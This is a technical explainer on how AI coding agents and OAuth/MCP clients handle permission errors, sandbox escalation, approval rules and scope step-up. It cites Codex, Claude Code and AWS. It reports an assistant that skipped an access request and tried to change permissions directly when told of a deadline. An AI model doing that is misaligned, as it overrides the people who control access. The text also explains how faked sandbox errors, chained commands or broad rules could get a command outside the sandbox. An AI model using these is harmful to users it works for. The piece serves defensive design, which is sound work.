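The agent may also ask before anything has failed. It can ask to open a program with a window, such as a browser, or to run a destructive command like `rm` (delete) or `git reset` that the user did not explicitly ask for. Deleting a file in the project folder needs no extra access, but the agent asks so that the user can decide. However, if it asks by setting "require_escalated", an approved `rm` also runs outside the sandbox, where a mistake in the path could delete files that the sandbox would have protected.

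The list ends with a general instruction to be judicious, to escalate if the user's request requires it, and not to use other tools to get around approvals.

### Network errors become grounds for a request

OpenAI widened the second condition on 27 February 2026, in pull request #13051. *Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026) describes the test that prompted the change. In an empty folder, with the on-request policy and the usual sandbox, the developer asked Codex to build a new Rust program with one dependency, the anyhow package, and to try installing it. The download failed with "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io". Codex could treat this as a temporary fault and stop without asking for access, but waiting would not have helped because the sandbox had no network.

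The new wording adds "a likely sandbox-related network error" to the reasons for requesting access. Its examples are a failed host lookup, a failure to reach a package registry or its index, and a failed dependency download.

To check the change, daniel-oai proposed rebuilding Codex and repeating the same test. The model should then be "more likely" to ask. The description doesn't include success rates from before or after the change. It also doesn't include a test of a network error that the sandbox did not cause, the case where the new wording could do harm.

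In the default sandbox, the new wording is almost always right that the sandbox stopped the download, because the network is off and every lookup of an outside host fails. The old behaviour was the safer of the two mistakes, but it left the user with an unfinished task and perhaps unaware that one approval would have let the agent finish it. The agent should still check the package's name before it asks for access, since the lookup error can hide a misspelling.

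False alarms happen when the user has turned the network on. The same sentence still applies, but now a registry may be down or return 404 for a package that does not exist. A private registry may reject an expired password, which is a permission failure. All of these are failures of "registry/index access", and the agent's only reason not to request escalation is the word "likely".

Downloads sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to permissions. In *Codex cloud*, a forum post about the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, a user complained that network problems made the setup script fail perhaps 30% of the time, though retrying generally worked. OpenAI gives setup scripts network access, so a missing network permission is an unlikely cause. An agent that responded to such failures by requesting more access and retrying would see most of its retries succeed, and might conclude that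 the extra access had helped.

A sandbox can also break name lookups by accident. In *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a reply on behalf of Cursor's team attributed users' lookup failures to a known bug and suggested running commands without the sandbox in the meantime. That fixes the lookups, but the user loses all of the sandbox's protection because of a fault in one part of it.

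Most of these false alarms would disappear if the agent read the network setting before asking.

The agent can also request access for a narrower command than the one that failed. In the Rust example, `cargo fetch` downloads the dependencies without compiling them. Compiling is riskier because a Rust package can include a script that runs during the build, as `anyhow` does. The agent could request escalation for `cargo fetch` alone, then run `cargo build --offline` inside the sandbox. Its instructions are to rerun the failed command, but it writes the new request itself and can choose a narrower command. The on-failure harness could only repeat the original command.

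### How long an approval lasts

Bolin's *feat: include available decisions in command approval requests* (2026) lists the answers a user may be able to give. Each prompt offers only those that fit the request.

| Answer | What the agent may do | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Run this command | One run |
| Approve for the session | Run this command, and later ones covered by the same saved approval | The session ends |
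| Approve with a command rule | Run every command that begins with the listed words | Someone removes the rule |
| Set a host rule | Connect to one host, or never connect to it | Someone removes the rule |
| Decline | Carry on and try something else | |
| Cancel | Nothing, until the user's next instruction | |

A lasting command rule grants much broader access than it may appear to. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex runs any command that matches an "allow" rule outside the sandbox without prompting the user. When a user adds a command to the allow list from a prompt, Codex saves the rule in the user's settings folder, so it also applies to later sessions in other projects.

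At first, Codex derived the proposed rule from the command by a fixed method. In January 2026, OpenAI let the model choose the rule instead (Hurd, 2026, *feat(core) RequestRule*). A week later, Hurd revised the guidance to make the proposal optional and tighten the limits on it. The model should propose a rule that covers similar future requests, but avoid very broad ones such as `["python3"]`, which would allow any Python program. It must never propose a rule for destructive commands like `rm`, or for commands that contain a block of inline text, which could itself be a script.

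The instructions also list good examples, but two of them, `["pytest"]` and `["cargo", "test"]`, are questionable. They allow the agent to run a project's tests, which are programs that a coding agent often writes itself. Under a lasting rule for `pytest`, the agent could put any Python code into a test file and run it outside the sandbox without a prompt. If the user later opened a stranger's project, the agent could run the stranger's tests the same way. In practice, the `pytest` rule allows nearly as much as the `python3` rule that the instructions forbid.

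Chen's sample request has a similar problem. To create one empty file, the agent ran `install` and proposed a rule allowing any command that begins with `install -D`. Since `install` copies files, the rule would have let the agent write other files elsewhere without asking.

Users make such rules themselves, too. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and attributed this to frustration with prompts. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. A broad rule prevents many of those interruptions, but it also takes away the user's chance to refuse the actions it allows.

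An agent, or a malicious instruction file, might try to abuse a rule by attaching a harmful command to an allowed one, as in `git add . && rm -rf /`. Codex protects against this by splitting simple chains into separate commands and applying the strictest decision to the whole chain. If a script uses features that make splitting unreliable, such as variables or redirected output, Codex checks it as a single command, which a rule that allows `git add` would not match.

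### How much access an approval gives

Even a single approved run gives too much access if the command needs one folder and gets access to the whole machine. In February 2026 OpenAI added a narrower kind of request, which lets the model ask to run a command inside the sandbox with an extra permission, such as writing to a specific folder (Hurd, 2026, *feat(core) Introduce Feature::RequestPermissions*). This is much closer to least privilege. If an agent needs to save a report in another folder, it can get write access to that folder and still have no network access.

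Two weeks later, OpenAI added a separate tool for requesting permissions during a task. Mousseau (2026) explains in *Add request permissions tool* that the user's app can grant only part of what the agent asked for. If the agent asks for access to two folders and the network, the app can grant access to just one folder.

Users can avoid some requests by setting narrow permissions in advance. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that list which folders a command may read or write and which hosts it may reach. For the Rust example, a profile could allow the package index and the download server and block everything else. The agent could then install the anyhow package inside the sandbox without asking for approval. The package could still be unsafe, but its build script could not send the user's files to a blocked host. These limits cover sandboxed commands. OpenAI notes that approved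 escalations have their own controls, so a profile that blocks access to password files may not protect them once a "require_escalated" request is approved.

Narrow permissions also have to stay in force when a script is rerun. On 26 February 2026, Bolin fixed a case in which they could be lost, in *feat: include sandbox config with escalation request* (#12839). Codex can use "skills", packaged instructions and scripts for particular tasks, and a skill could declare the permissions its scripts needed. An approval could make the harness run a script again, but it could not include the sandbox settings for that second run. A script that had declared no permissions could therefore run with no sandbox. A script that had declared a narrow set could lose its limits on the rerun, or later, when the harness reused an approval saved for the session. In either case, the script could get more access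 than the user had meant to allow.

The bug arose partly because the code used an empty value to mean more than one thing. After the fix, each rerun had to specify one of three modes: no sandbox, the current sandbox, or an exact set of permissions. A script with no declared permissions got the current sandbox, so missing information no longer removed the limits. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of fail-safe default. By late March, OpenAI had removed the special route for skill scripts. Any harness that saves approvals without saving their limits could have the same bug.

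### A database command that worked when escalated

A user's bug report shows how hard it can be to learn from a successful escalation. In *Sandboxed DNS resolution intermittently fails for external Postgres endpoints*, the user ran a command from the Codex desktop app on a Mac to connect to an external Postgres database. In the default sandbox, the command intermittently failed with "no such host". When the user ran the same command with escalated permissions, it succeeded immediately. The user concluded that the fault seemed to lie in the sandbox or its name lookups, not in the database service.

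That may be right, but the word "intermittently" is a reason to doubt it. A sandbox with no network access should stop the command every time. If some sandboxed runs reached the database, a simple network block can't explain the failures.

An unreliable DNS server could explain them. The first lookup might time out, and the server might have found and stored the address by the time of the second. The second run would then succeed inside or outside the sandbox, but the only difference the user would notice between the runs is that the second was escalated.

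A sandbox bug like Cursor's is also possible, as is a combination of the two. Codex's optional network proxy looks up a host before allowing a connection, to check that its address is not private. OpenAI says Codex blocks the host if this lookup fails or times out. If the DNS server is slow, the proxy might block a connection that would have succeeded outside the sandbox, where the program could wait longer for an answer.

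One success outside the sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox caused the earlier failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two equally likely explanations. Either the sandbox is at fault and the command always works outside it, or lookups fail 30% of the time everywhere, so the command works 70% of the time even outside the sandbox. After one success outside the sandbox, the probability that the sandbox is at fault rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.7), or about 59%. Five successes in a row would raise it to about 86% if the lookups were independent. Real faults tend to come in bursts, so the evidence would be weaker than that.

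A second run inside the sandbox would provide the missing comparison. If it works, the agent can continue without any new access. If it fails, the agent can look up the host several times in the sandbox while the user does the same in an ordinary terminal. Failures in only one of the two places would be good evidence about the sandbox, without anyone having to rerun the database command, which may change the database.

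### What to check before running a command twice

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an account's balance to 100 is idempotent, but adding 100 to the balance is not. Reading data is also idempotent, because it changes nothing. The IETF's HTTP standard advises programs not to repeat a non-idempotent web request automatically unless they know that repeating it is safe or that the first attempt never took effect.

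A "no such host" error means only that the connection that failed wrote nothing, since a program can't write to a database it can't find. Suppose a script imports three files of orders and opens a new connection for each. The first two imports succeed, the third lookup fails, and the script exits with "no such host". If the agent reruns the whole script, it imports the first two files again. Retrying inside the sandbox first, to avoid needless escalation, carries the same risk of duplicate orders.

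Before retrying, the agent should find out how far the first attempt got. The output may show which steps finished, and a read-only query can show whether the new orders are already there. After a timeout, the agent should also check whether the first attempt is still running, because the two could interfere with each other.

The command may be designed so that the retry is safe. If the script puts all its changes in one transaction, the database keeps either all of them or none. But if the connection drops while the transaction is finishing, the agent may not know which happened, so it still has to check the database. If each order has a unique number, the script can have Postgres skip orders already in the database. This makes the import idempotent, as long as the script does nothing else with lasting effects, such as sending a confirmation email.

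If the first two files are already in the database, the agent should import only the third. If it can't tell, it should ask the user before trying again. If the remaining step needs to run outside the sandbox, the justification should mention the earlier attempt, for example: "Two of the three files are already imported. Do you want to import the last one outside the sandbox?"

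## Claude Code's option to retry outside the sandbox

Claude Code also relies on the model to diagnose why a command failed. The model may then run the command again without the sandbox if a permission check allows it. A user can forbid these retries, or change only the limit that stopped the command. The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands.

### Two barriers and their errors

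The first barrier limits access to files, and the operating system enforces it through Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. It can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user denies access to them. Some files in the project folder, such as Claude Code's own settings, stay read-only because a command that could edit them could gain more access later. In Git's folder, Claude Code protects only the configuration file and the scripts that Git runs automatically, so an ordinary commit works, whereas Codex's sandbox blocks it.

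The second barrier keeps sandboxed commands from connecting directly to the internet. Claude Code runs a proxy outside the sandbox and uses environment variables to direct commands to it. It checks each host name against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. When a command tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, the connection normally waits while the user decides whether to allow it, either for the session or permanently.

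Waiting has two advantages over failing and retrying. As with Codex's proxy, nobody has to infer from an error message that something was blocked. The command also continues from where it paused, so a script that has already imported two files of orders won't import them again.

If the user's settings rule out asking, or the program doesn't use the proxy, the command fails with one of these errors.

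| What the sandbox blocked | Error on macOS | Error on Linux | Smallest change that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A write outside the permitted folders | "Operation not permitted" | "Read-only file system" | Allow that folder |
| A program that uses the proxy, connecting to a host not on the list | 403 from the proxy | 403 from the proxy | Allow that host |
| A program that ignores the proxy | "Operation not permitted" or "Could not resolve host" | "Network is unreachable" or "Temporary failure in name resolution" | Run that program outside the sandbox |
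| An allowed host name that points to the user's own machine | 403 that names the kind of address | 403 that names the kind of address | Allow that address and port |

Failures are hardest to diagnose in programs that ignore the proxy, as most database drivers do. These programs fail even if the user has allowed the host. An agent that reads "Temporary failure in name resolution" may wait for the error to clear, though it never will. It may also test the same host with curl, which uses the proxy, and wrongly conclude from a successful connection that the sandbox isn't the problem.

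When Claude Code blocks a connection, it adds the name of the denied host to the command's result, so the model can distinguish the proxy's refusal from a website's own 403. A 403 was harder to interpret in the test environment that Davidovich and colleagues described, because the proxy gave no explanation.

### From a blocked command to a retry

Suppose the agent runs a build script that ends by copying the finished program to `~/bin`, a folder in the user's home directory. The user has chosen "auto-allow", the sandbox mode that skips prompts for most sandboxed commands.

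1. Claude Code runs the script in the sandbox without asking the user.
2. The operating system refuses the copy, and the script stops with "Operation not permitted".
3. The model reads the output and decides what to do. It may submit the same command again with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`.
4. Claude Code puts the new request through its ordinary permission check.
5. If the request passes, the whole script runs again from the beginning, with all of the user's access.

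The first step presumably accounts for most of the 84% fall in permission prompts that Anthropic reported from internal use. The company didn't report how many of the remaining prompts were for retries, or how often a retry fixed the problem. The figure is therefore evidence for the sandbox, but little evidence either way about the value of retrying outside it.

The check in the fourth step depends on the permission mode, Claude Code's name for its approval policy.

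| Permission mode | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual or "acceptEdits" | The user sees a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)" |
| Auto | A second model reviews the command |
| "dontAsk" | Claude Code refuses it |
| "bypassPermissions" | It runs without a prompt |

In "bypassPermissions" mode, the model can leave the sandbox whenever it decides to, so the sandbox protects against accidents but not against a model that an attacker has misled.

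A retry can also run without a prompt in manual mode. Users often write rules that approve commands they run frequently, such as `Bash(curl *)` for every curl command. Anthropic warns that such a rule also approves running the command outside the sandbox. A user who only wanted fewer prompts about downloads has therefore allowed downloads from any host to any folder. A rule for a package manager would be worse, because a hostile package could use a fake sandbox error to trick the model into retrying outside the sandbox, and no one would see a prompt.

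Users can close this gap with a rule that requires a prompt for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`. This rule overrides the approval rules and works even in "bypassPermissions" mode. Anyone who keeps both retries and broad approval rules should probably add it.

### What the model counts as evidence

Anthropic's documentation says that the model analyses the failure before it retries, but doesn't list the errors that should make it suspect the sandbox. An earlier prompt was more specific. Southbridge Research's *Prompt Engineering*, an analysis of Claude Code's instructions, reproduces a rule labelled "most important", which told the model always to retry outside the sandbox after a permission or network error. Its examples were "Permission denied", "Unknown host" and "Operation not permitted". The reason given was that such errors came from the sandbox and did not mean the command was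 wrong.

That was often true, because the early sandbox allowed no network access or file writes. But the same messages can have other causes, and the word "always" discouraged the model from looking for them in the rest of the output.

Later instructions give the model another option. Piebald, which makes software for AI developers, uses a script to extract the prompts from each published version of Claude Code. As of June 2026, its *Claude Code System Prompts* (2025) listed an instruction that Piebald summarised as "Work with user to adjust sandbox settings on failure". In the build example, a model that follows this instruction can suggest allowing `~/bin` instead of asking to run the whole script outside the sandbox.

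### Turning the retry off

A user can forbid retries outside the sandbox by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, an option labeled "Strict sandbox mode" in the sandbox menu. Claude Code then ignores the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. A wrong diagnosis or a faked error can still waste the agent's time, but it can't make the command run outside the sandbox.

The main argument for allowing retries outside the sandbox is that some tools don't work inside it. Docker, which runs programs in containers, is incompatible with the sandbox. An ordinary Git merge can also fail with the error "unable to unlink old" if it has to replace a file that the sandbox protects. Anthropic tells users to approve a retry or run the Git command themselves in another terminal. In strict mode, they can only run it themselves. This is a small nuisance for someone at the keyboard, but an overnight task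 would have to wait until morning.

Other incompatibilities can be avoided without extra access. For example, the testing tool Jest may hang because it uses Watchman, a file-watching program that doesn't work in the sandbox. Running `jest --no-watchman` avoids the problem. An agent that can always ask to retry a command outside the sandbox has less reason to look for such an option.

If Claude Code can retry commands outside the sandbox, the sandbox's protection also depends on every later approval, including those granted by old rules the user may have forgotten. Strict mode therefore seems better for strangers' code and unattended work. A retry that always prompts is easier to justify on a familiar project with the user present.

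Until version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could override the user's choice of strict mode, so opening a downloaded project could turn retries outside the sandbox back on. Claude Code now keeps the user's setting.

Even in strict mode, the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs run with the user's full access. For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine.

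### Commands that always run outside

The `excludedCommands` setting lists commands that run outside the sandbox from the start, even in strict mode. The user chooses these commands in advance, so nobody has to interpret an error. The commands still go through the permission check, but an approval rule can let them run without a prompt.

Excluding a command can be dangerous if the command follows instructions in a file. Excluding Python would create the same problem as Codex's lasting rule for `pytest`. Anthropic gives `docker compose *` as an example entry, but also warns that `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that the agent may be able to edit.

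Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, a guide for a framework that runs Claude Code with stricter settings, rules out excluding Docker from the sandbox, because Docker commands pass their requests to a background service that can typically read and change most of the user's files. Magpie instead sends the requests through a gateway outside the sandbox, which blocks some of them, such as a request to give a container access to `~/.ssh`, the folder for the user's login keys. If the gateway blocks a request, the agent must stop and show the user the relevant log lines, without trying another route. This is safer but less convenient, because BuildKit, Docker's newer build system, can't work through the gateway, so the user has to run those builds in a terminal.

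Exclusions can also fail in confusing ways, because Claude Code matches them against the whole command line. Magpie excludes `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, because on a Mac it needs system services that the sandbox blocks. A plain `gh api` command runs outside the sandbox and works. If the agent adds `| head -1` to show only the first line, the whole command stays in the sandbox and fails with a certificate error or "HTTP 401: Requires authentication".

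The 401 appears because the sandbox has stopped `gh` from reading the login from the Mac's password store. The login is valid, so the user doesn't need to log in again, though the 401 might lead the agent to ask for that. The agent can fix the error without new access by dropping the second command, because `gh` can select part of its own output with the option `--jq`.

### When the sandbox cannot start

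The sandbox needs Bubblewrap on Linux, and on Windows it runs only inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it and, according to the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* documentation, shows the user a warning. Strict mode doesn't prevent this fallback, because it only controls commands while the sandbox is running.

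Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. A missing package then stops the work rather than removing the protection, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on fail-safe defaults.

The default lets a developer with an incomplete installation keep working. The ordinary permission prompts presumably return, since auto-allow approves only commands that run in the sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` would also stop Claude Code from starting for anyone on a team who uses Windows without WSL2. A warning may be enough when someone is at the keyboard, but nobody reads it in a scheduled job. An organisation that requires the sandbox needs both strict mode and `failIfUnavailable`.

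### Changing the limit instead of leaving the sandbox

A command that needs one more folder or host can still run inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends allowing access to that folder rather than excluding the tool from the sandbox. Apache Magpie's guide takes the same approach in its list of failures, which gives the symptom, cause and fix for each. For a new failure, it advises recording the exact error and working out which layer caused it. The cause may be the file limits, the network limits, or a permission rule that blocked the command before the sandbox was involved. The fix should then be to allow the most specific path or host that makes the command work.

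In one entry, the agent can't sign a commit. The user has set Git to sign every commit with an SSH key on a hardware device, and touches the device to approve each signature. The agent runs `git commit`, which fails with "Couldn't load public key", the path of a file in `~/.ssh`, and "No such file or directory".

The commit fails in well under a second, while a device waiting for a touch takes about 15 seconds to time out, so the failure happens before the device is involved. If the agent tries to read the first byte of the file with another program, it gets "Operation not permitted", which suggests that the sandbox is blocking access. The error looks like an ordinary failure, so an agent that missed these signs might create a new key or turn signing off.

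To sign the commit, Git starts a program called `ssh-keygen`, which must first read the public half of the key. Magpie's settings block the whole of `~/.ssh` because the folder may also contain private keys, and `ssh-keygen` reports the hidden file as missing. The command `git config --get user.signingkey` prints the file's path, and the user adds it to Claude Code's settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
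    "filesystem": {
      "allowRead": ["~/.ssh/id_ed25519_sk.pub"]
    }
  }
}
```

The user has to make or approve this change, because a sandboxed command can't write to the settings file. The table compares the change with running the commit outside the sandbox.

| | Allow the one file | Run the commit outside |
|---|---|---|
| Extra files it can read | One public key, which is not secret | Everything the user can read, including private keys |
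| Extra files it can change | None | Everything the user can change |
| Extra network access | None | Any host |
| What gets the access | Every later sandboxed command | This commit and any scripts Git runs with it |
| How long it lasts | Until someone removes the entry | One run |

The scripts are a serious risk because many projects have Git run their own checks before each commit. Outside the sandbox, those checks would run with the user's full access, and the agent may have edited them.

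The permanent entry adds almost no risk here because a public key is meant to be shared. A permanent entry for a folder of customer records would be riskier, since every later command could read them. Claude Code's auto mode can allow network access to a host for a single command, which keeps the permission narrow and brief.

Allowing the file may only lead to another error, because `ssh-keygen` also has to contact a helper program that can use the private key, through a local channel called a Unix socket. On a Mac, the user can allow that one socket. On Linux, if Claude Code's optional socket filter is active, the user can only fix the error with a setting that allows every socket visible inside the sandbox, possibly including Docker's. Apache Magpie accepts a single run outside the sandbox in this case. That may well be safer, because the extra access ends with the commit, while the setting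 would also apply to all later commands.

Some failures can be fixed without giving the agent more access. For example, a program that writes directly to `/tmp` on Linux gets the error "Read-only file system", but the agent can fix this by pointing the program to the writable temporary folder that the sandbox already provides.

Magpie also runs a script after every command that searches the output for known error messages and shows the model the matching entry. The script can't help when there is no error. If the user keeps Git's automatic checks in a shared folder that the sandbox hides, Git finds no checks to run and the commit succeeds without them. The first sign of the problem may be a failed check on the project's server. Magpie fixes this by letting sandboxed commands read that one folder, and it includes a diagnostic tool that tests from inside the sandbox whether Git can find the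 checks.

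## OAuth and the Model Context Protocol: errors that name the missing permission

A sandboxed program often gets only a generic error, so Codex and Claude Code have to infer the cause from the error's text. An online service can name the missing permission, because the program that refuses a request also writes the reply. The agent then doesn't have to guess which permission it lacks, though someone still has to decide whether to grant it.

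### Tokens, scopes and tools

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The user signs in to an authorization server, which shows what access the program is requesting. If the user agrees, the server issues a token, a string that the program sends with each request. The token has scopes, labels such as `files:read` that limit what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) leaves each service to define its own scopes, which are meant to be read by programs rather than users. It also recommends tokens that last an hour or less, to limit the damage if one leaks.

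Scopes normally give a program only rights that the user already has. A token with `files:write` doesn't let a program change files that the user can't change.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The owner of a calendar or a database runs an MCP server, which lists tools such as "create event". An MCP client, usually part of the harness, passes the model's calls to the server and returns the results. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which sets out the access rules in the revision of 28 July 2026, applies OAuth to servers that the client reaches over HTTP, but supporting it is optional. A server that runs as a local program gets its credentials from its environment instead, so its permission errors may be as vague as any other command's.

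### Missing sign-in and missing scope

OAuth's error codes separate problems that a bare 401 or 403 would run together.

| Reply | Meaning | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| 401 with no error code | The request had no token | Signing in |
| 401, `invalid_token` | The token has expired, or is invalid for another reason | A new token with the same scopes |
| 401, `insufficient_user_authentication` | The user signed in too long ago, or by too weak a method | Signing in again |
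| 403, `insufficient_scope` | The token is valid but doesn't cover this action | A token with the missing scope |
| 403 with no error code | Some other refusal | Depends on the reason |

Renewing an expired token only restores the access the agent already had, so it isn't escalation. An agent that requested broader scopes after every 401 would be escalating for no reason.

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) added the error code `insufficient_user_authentication`, which a service returns when a request needs a stronger or more recent sign-in. Its example is a shop that requires more proof of identity for expensive purchases. The error response can specify which sign-in methods are accepted and how recently, in seconds, the user must have signed in.

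For a missing scope, an MCP server's reply looks like this, slightly shortened:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write",
                         error_description="File write permission required for this operation"
```

Jones and Hardt made the `scope` field optional. MCP recommends the field but doesn't require it, so a client may learn that a scope is missing without learning which one.

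### The step-up procedure

MCP calls the process of getting a token with more scopes "step-up authorization". For example, an agent whose token only covers `files:read` would need it to save a report.

1. The server refuses the call with a 403 that names `files:write`.
2. The client adds `files:write` to the scopes it requested earlier and sends the user to the authorization server.
3. The user reads the consent screen and agrees or declines.
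4. If the user agrees, the client receives a new token and repeats the call.

This is escalation, but only by the named permission, and the user decides whether to grant it. The model doesn't have to diagnose the error. Repeating the call is also safer than a second run outside a sandbox, because a server normally checks the token before it starts the tool, so there is no half-finished work to duplicate. If a tool instead fails partway through because it lacks a permission, repeating the call can duplicate the work already done. MCP recommends that servers name every scope an operation needs at once, mainly to spare users several rounds of consent.

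The client should repeat the call "no more than a few times" and then treat the failure as permanent. The specification doesn't give an exact number. It also recommends that clients track earlier attempts at the same operation. A client acting for a user should try step-up authorization, while one acting on its own behalf may give up.

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes what can happen without a limit. His company's server had a tool for listing employees, which needed `employees:read`, and one for updating an employee's mood, which needed `employees:write`. He connected to it with an example client from MCP's software development kit. Listing employees worked, but when the agent tried to update a mood, the browser opened for consent again and again.

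The client was replacing its old scopes with the new one. After the first consent it could write but no longer read, so the next request that needed `employees:read` failed. The client then asked for `employees:read` alone and lost the ability to write. The task could never finish, even though every error in this loop was accurate and the user approved every request.

At the time, MCP recommended that servers repeat the scopes a client already had, and it didn't specify whether clients should add the server's list to their existing scopes or replace them. Soormally proposed that servers list only the scopes the operation needs and that clients add these to the ones they already have. The July 2026 revision works this way.

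Adding up scopes prevents the loop, but the token's permissions keep growing. An agent that needed to write one file can then write files for the rest of the session, which fits poorly with least privilege. For tokens from a stronger sign-in, Bertocci and Campbell suggest keeping the old token as well and choosing between the two for each call. An agent could do the same with scopes and use its `files:write` token only for writing. Under MCP's wording, the client also combines the new scope with those it previously *requested*, so a scope that the user declined last time may appear on the next consent screen.

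### Which errors reach the model

A missing scope normally produces an HTTP error, which the client handles. MCP has two other kinds of error for requests that pass the scope check. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines protocol errors as problems with the request itself, such as a malformed message or an unknown tool. The model may be able to correct tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format, which the server returns as an ordinary result marked `isError: true`.

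The client should show tool errors to the model, but doesn't have to show it protocol errors. In an example from *Errors*, a guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript software kit, a model requests a note called "drafts" that doesn't exist. The tool error reports that the note is missing and adds "Known ids: welcome", so the model can retry with an id that works. If this message had been sent as a protocol error, it would never have reached the model. MCP's earlier rules were ambiguous about whether bad arguments should produce tool errors or protocol errors. An MCP proposal recommended tool errors because tasks were failing that the model could have rescued.

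Rewording a call can't fix a permission failure. Anthropic warns server developers against reporting a missing scope as a tool error, because Claude's client passes the error text to the model and shows no sign-in prompt. The model then reads something like "please sign in" and can't do it. A 401 makes the client pause the call, run the sign-in process and retry, and a 403 with `insufficient_scope` makes it ask the user to consent again. The client treats any other 403 as final, which is a sensible default because a bare 403 gives no reason to think that a broader token would help.

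Other clients behave differently, and a precise error is of little use if the client doesn't act on it. According to *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's Apps SDK expects the sign-in challenge inside the tool result, whereas MCP's rules call for an HTTP error. In February 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor reported, in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, that no consent screen appeared after an insufficient-scope error, so they had to log out completely and start again.

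### A grant nobody made and a rule that forbids

The `insufficient_scope` error indicates that a permission is missing, but not whether anyone decided to withhold it. Error messages from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing platform, often do indicate this. AWS denies every action by default, and its *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* describes two ways a request can fail.

| | Implicit denial | Explicit denial |
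|---|---|---|
| Cause | No policy allows the action, and none forbids it | A policy contains a "Deny" statement for the action |
| Wording in the error | "because no identity-based policy allows the … action" | "with an explicit deny in a service control policy" |
| What it suggests | Perhaps nobody considered this need | Someone decided to forbid this |
| What the agent should do | Ask the user whether to request access | Stop, report the rule and look for a permitted alternative |

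Unlike a reviewer denial, an explicit denial is issued without anyone looking at the particular request, and the rule behind it may be out of date. But the agent has no grounds for treating the denial as an oversight. AWS's instructions for fixing an explicit denial end with removing the "Deny" statement. They are for administrators, but an agent with an administrator's rights could follow them to remove the rule meant to stop it. AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* adds that the statement can be removed if it is "no longer applicable", but the people responsible for the rule should judge whether that is so.

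An implicit denial is only weak evidence that an administrator overlooked a permission. When everything is forbidden by default, an administrator who doesn't want an agent to delete databases may just leave that permission out. The missing grant can be a reason for the agent to ask for access, but it doesn't show that the request should be approved.

The fix also depends on the type of policy. A permissions boundary, for example, sets the most that an account can do. If a request fails because no permissions boundary allows the action, giving the account an ordinary permission won't help. If several types of policy deny a request, AWS names only one in the error, so fixing that one may just lead to an error about another.

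In January 2026, AWS announced that these errors would also identify the exact policy responsible. The user can pass this identifier to an administrator, who no longer has to search through every policy of that type. AWS includes the identifier only when the request comes from the same account or organization as the policy, and doesn't reveal the policy's contents. Some AWS services don't use this error format.

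### View access to one dashboard

Suppose an employee, Emily, needs to see the usage dashboard for a customer, Acme, before a meeting tomorrow, so she asks her company's AI assistant to get her view access. This example comes from *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses.

Step-up authorization can't help here. Emily doesn't have access to the dashboard, so she can't lend it to the assistant by clicking "agree". Someone with authority over the dashboard has to grant it to her, and all the assistant needs is permission to submit the request. Vuppala's design gives it that and nothing more:

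1. The system takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session. The assistant finds the dashboard in a catalogue and asks her to choose if two match.
2. A policy check confirms that Emily works on the Acme account and may request view access.
3. The assistant shows Emily exactly what it will submit, and she confirms it.
4. The system records the assistant, Emily's account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for view access. This authority expires if the assistant doesn't use it.
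5. The request system checks the submission against the record, accepts it once and returns a tracking number.
6. After the approver agrees, a separate service checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. It then asks the application to grant the access.

If the system saves the request but the reply times out, the assistant can safely send the same request again and get the original tracking number without creating a second request. If the assistant changes the dashboard or asks for editing rights, Emily has to confirm again.

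While she waits, Emily mentions that the dashboard's owner is away and asks the assistant to just give her access. In a similar test by Vuppala's team, a tester told a real assistant about an absent owner and a deadline, and within seconds it skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. In the design, the application refuses such a change because the assistant's connection can only check access. The credential that can change access belongs to the separate service, and the assistant never receives it. Emily's assistant tells her that her request is waiting and offers a backup approver if the company's policy names one.

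Even after approval, a missing licence could stop Emily from opening the dashboard. The assistant therefore checks what her own account can do before it sends her the link. Checking with a service account would show only that the service account can see the dashboard.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests supports permissions this narrow by letting a program ask for one action on one resource. In *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope*, a message to the OAuth working group, Dmitry pointed out that a server couldn't tell the client which of these detailed permissions was missing. He suggested a new error, `insufficient_authorization`, that would include the details. Without an error like this, a server can tell the client that it needs a broad scope, but not that it needs access to the single dashboard.

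### When the server's answer isn't enough

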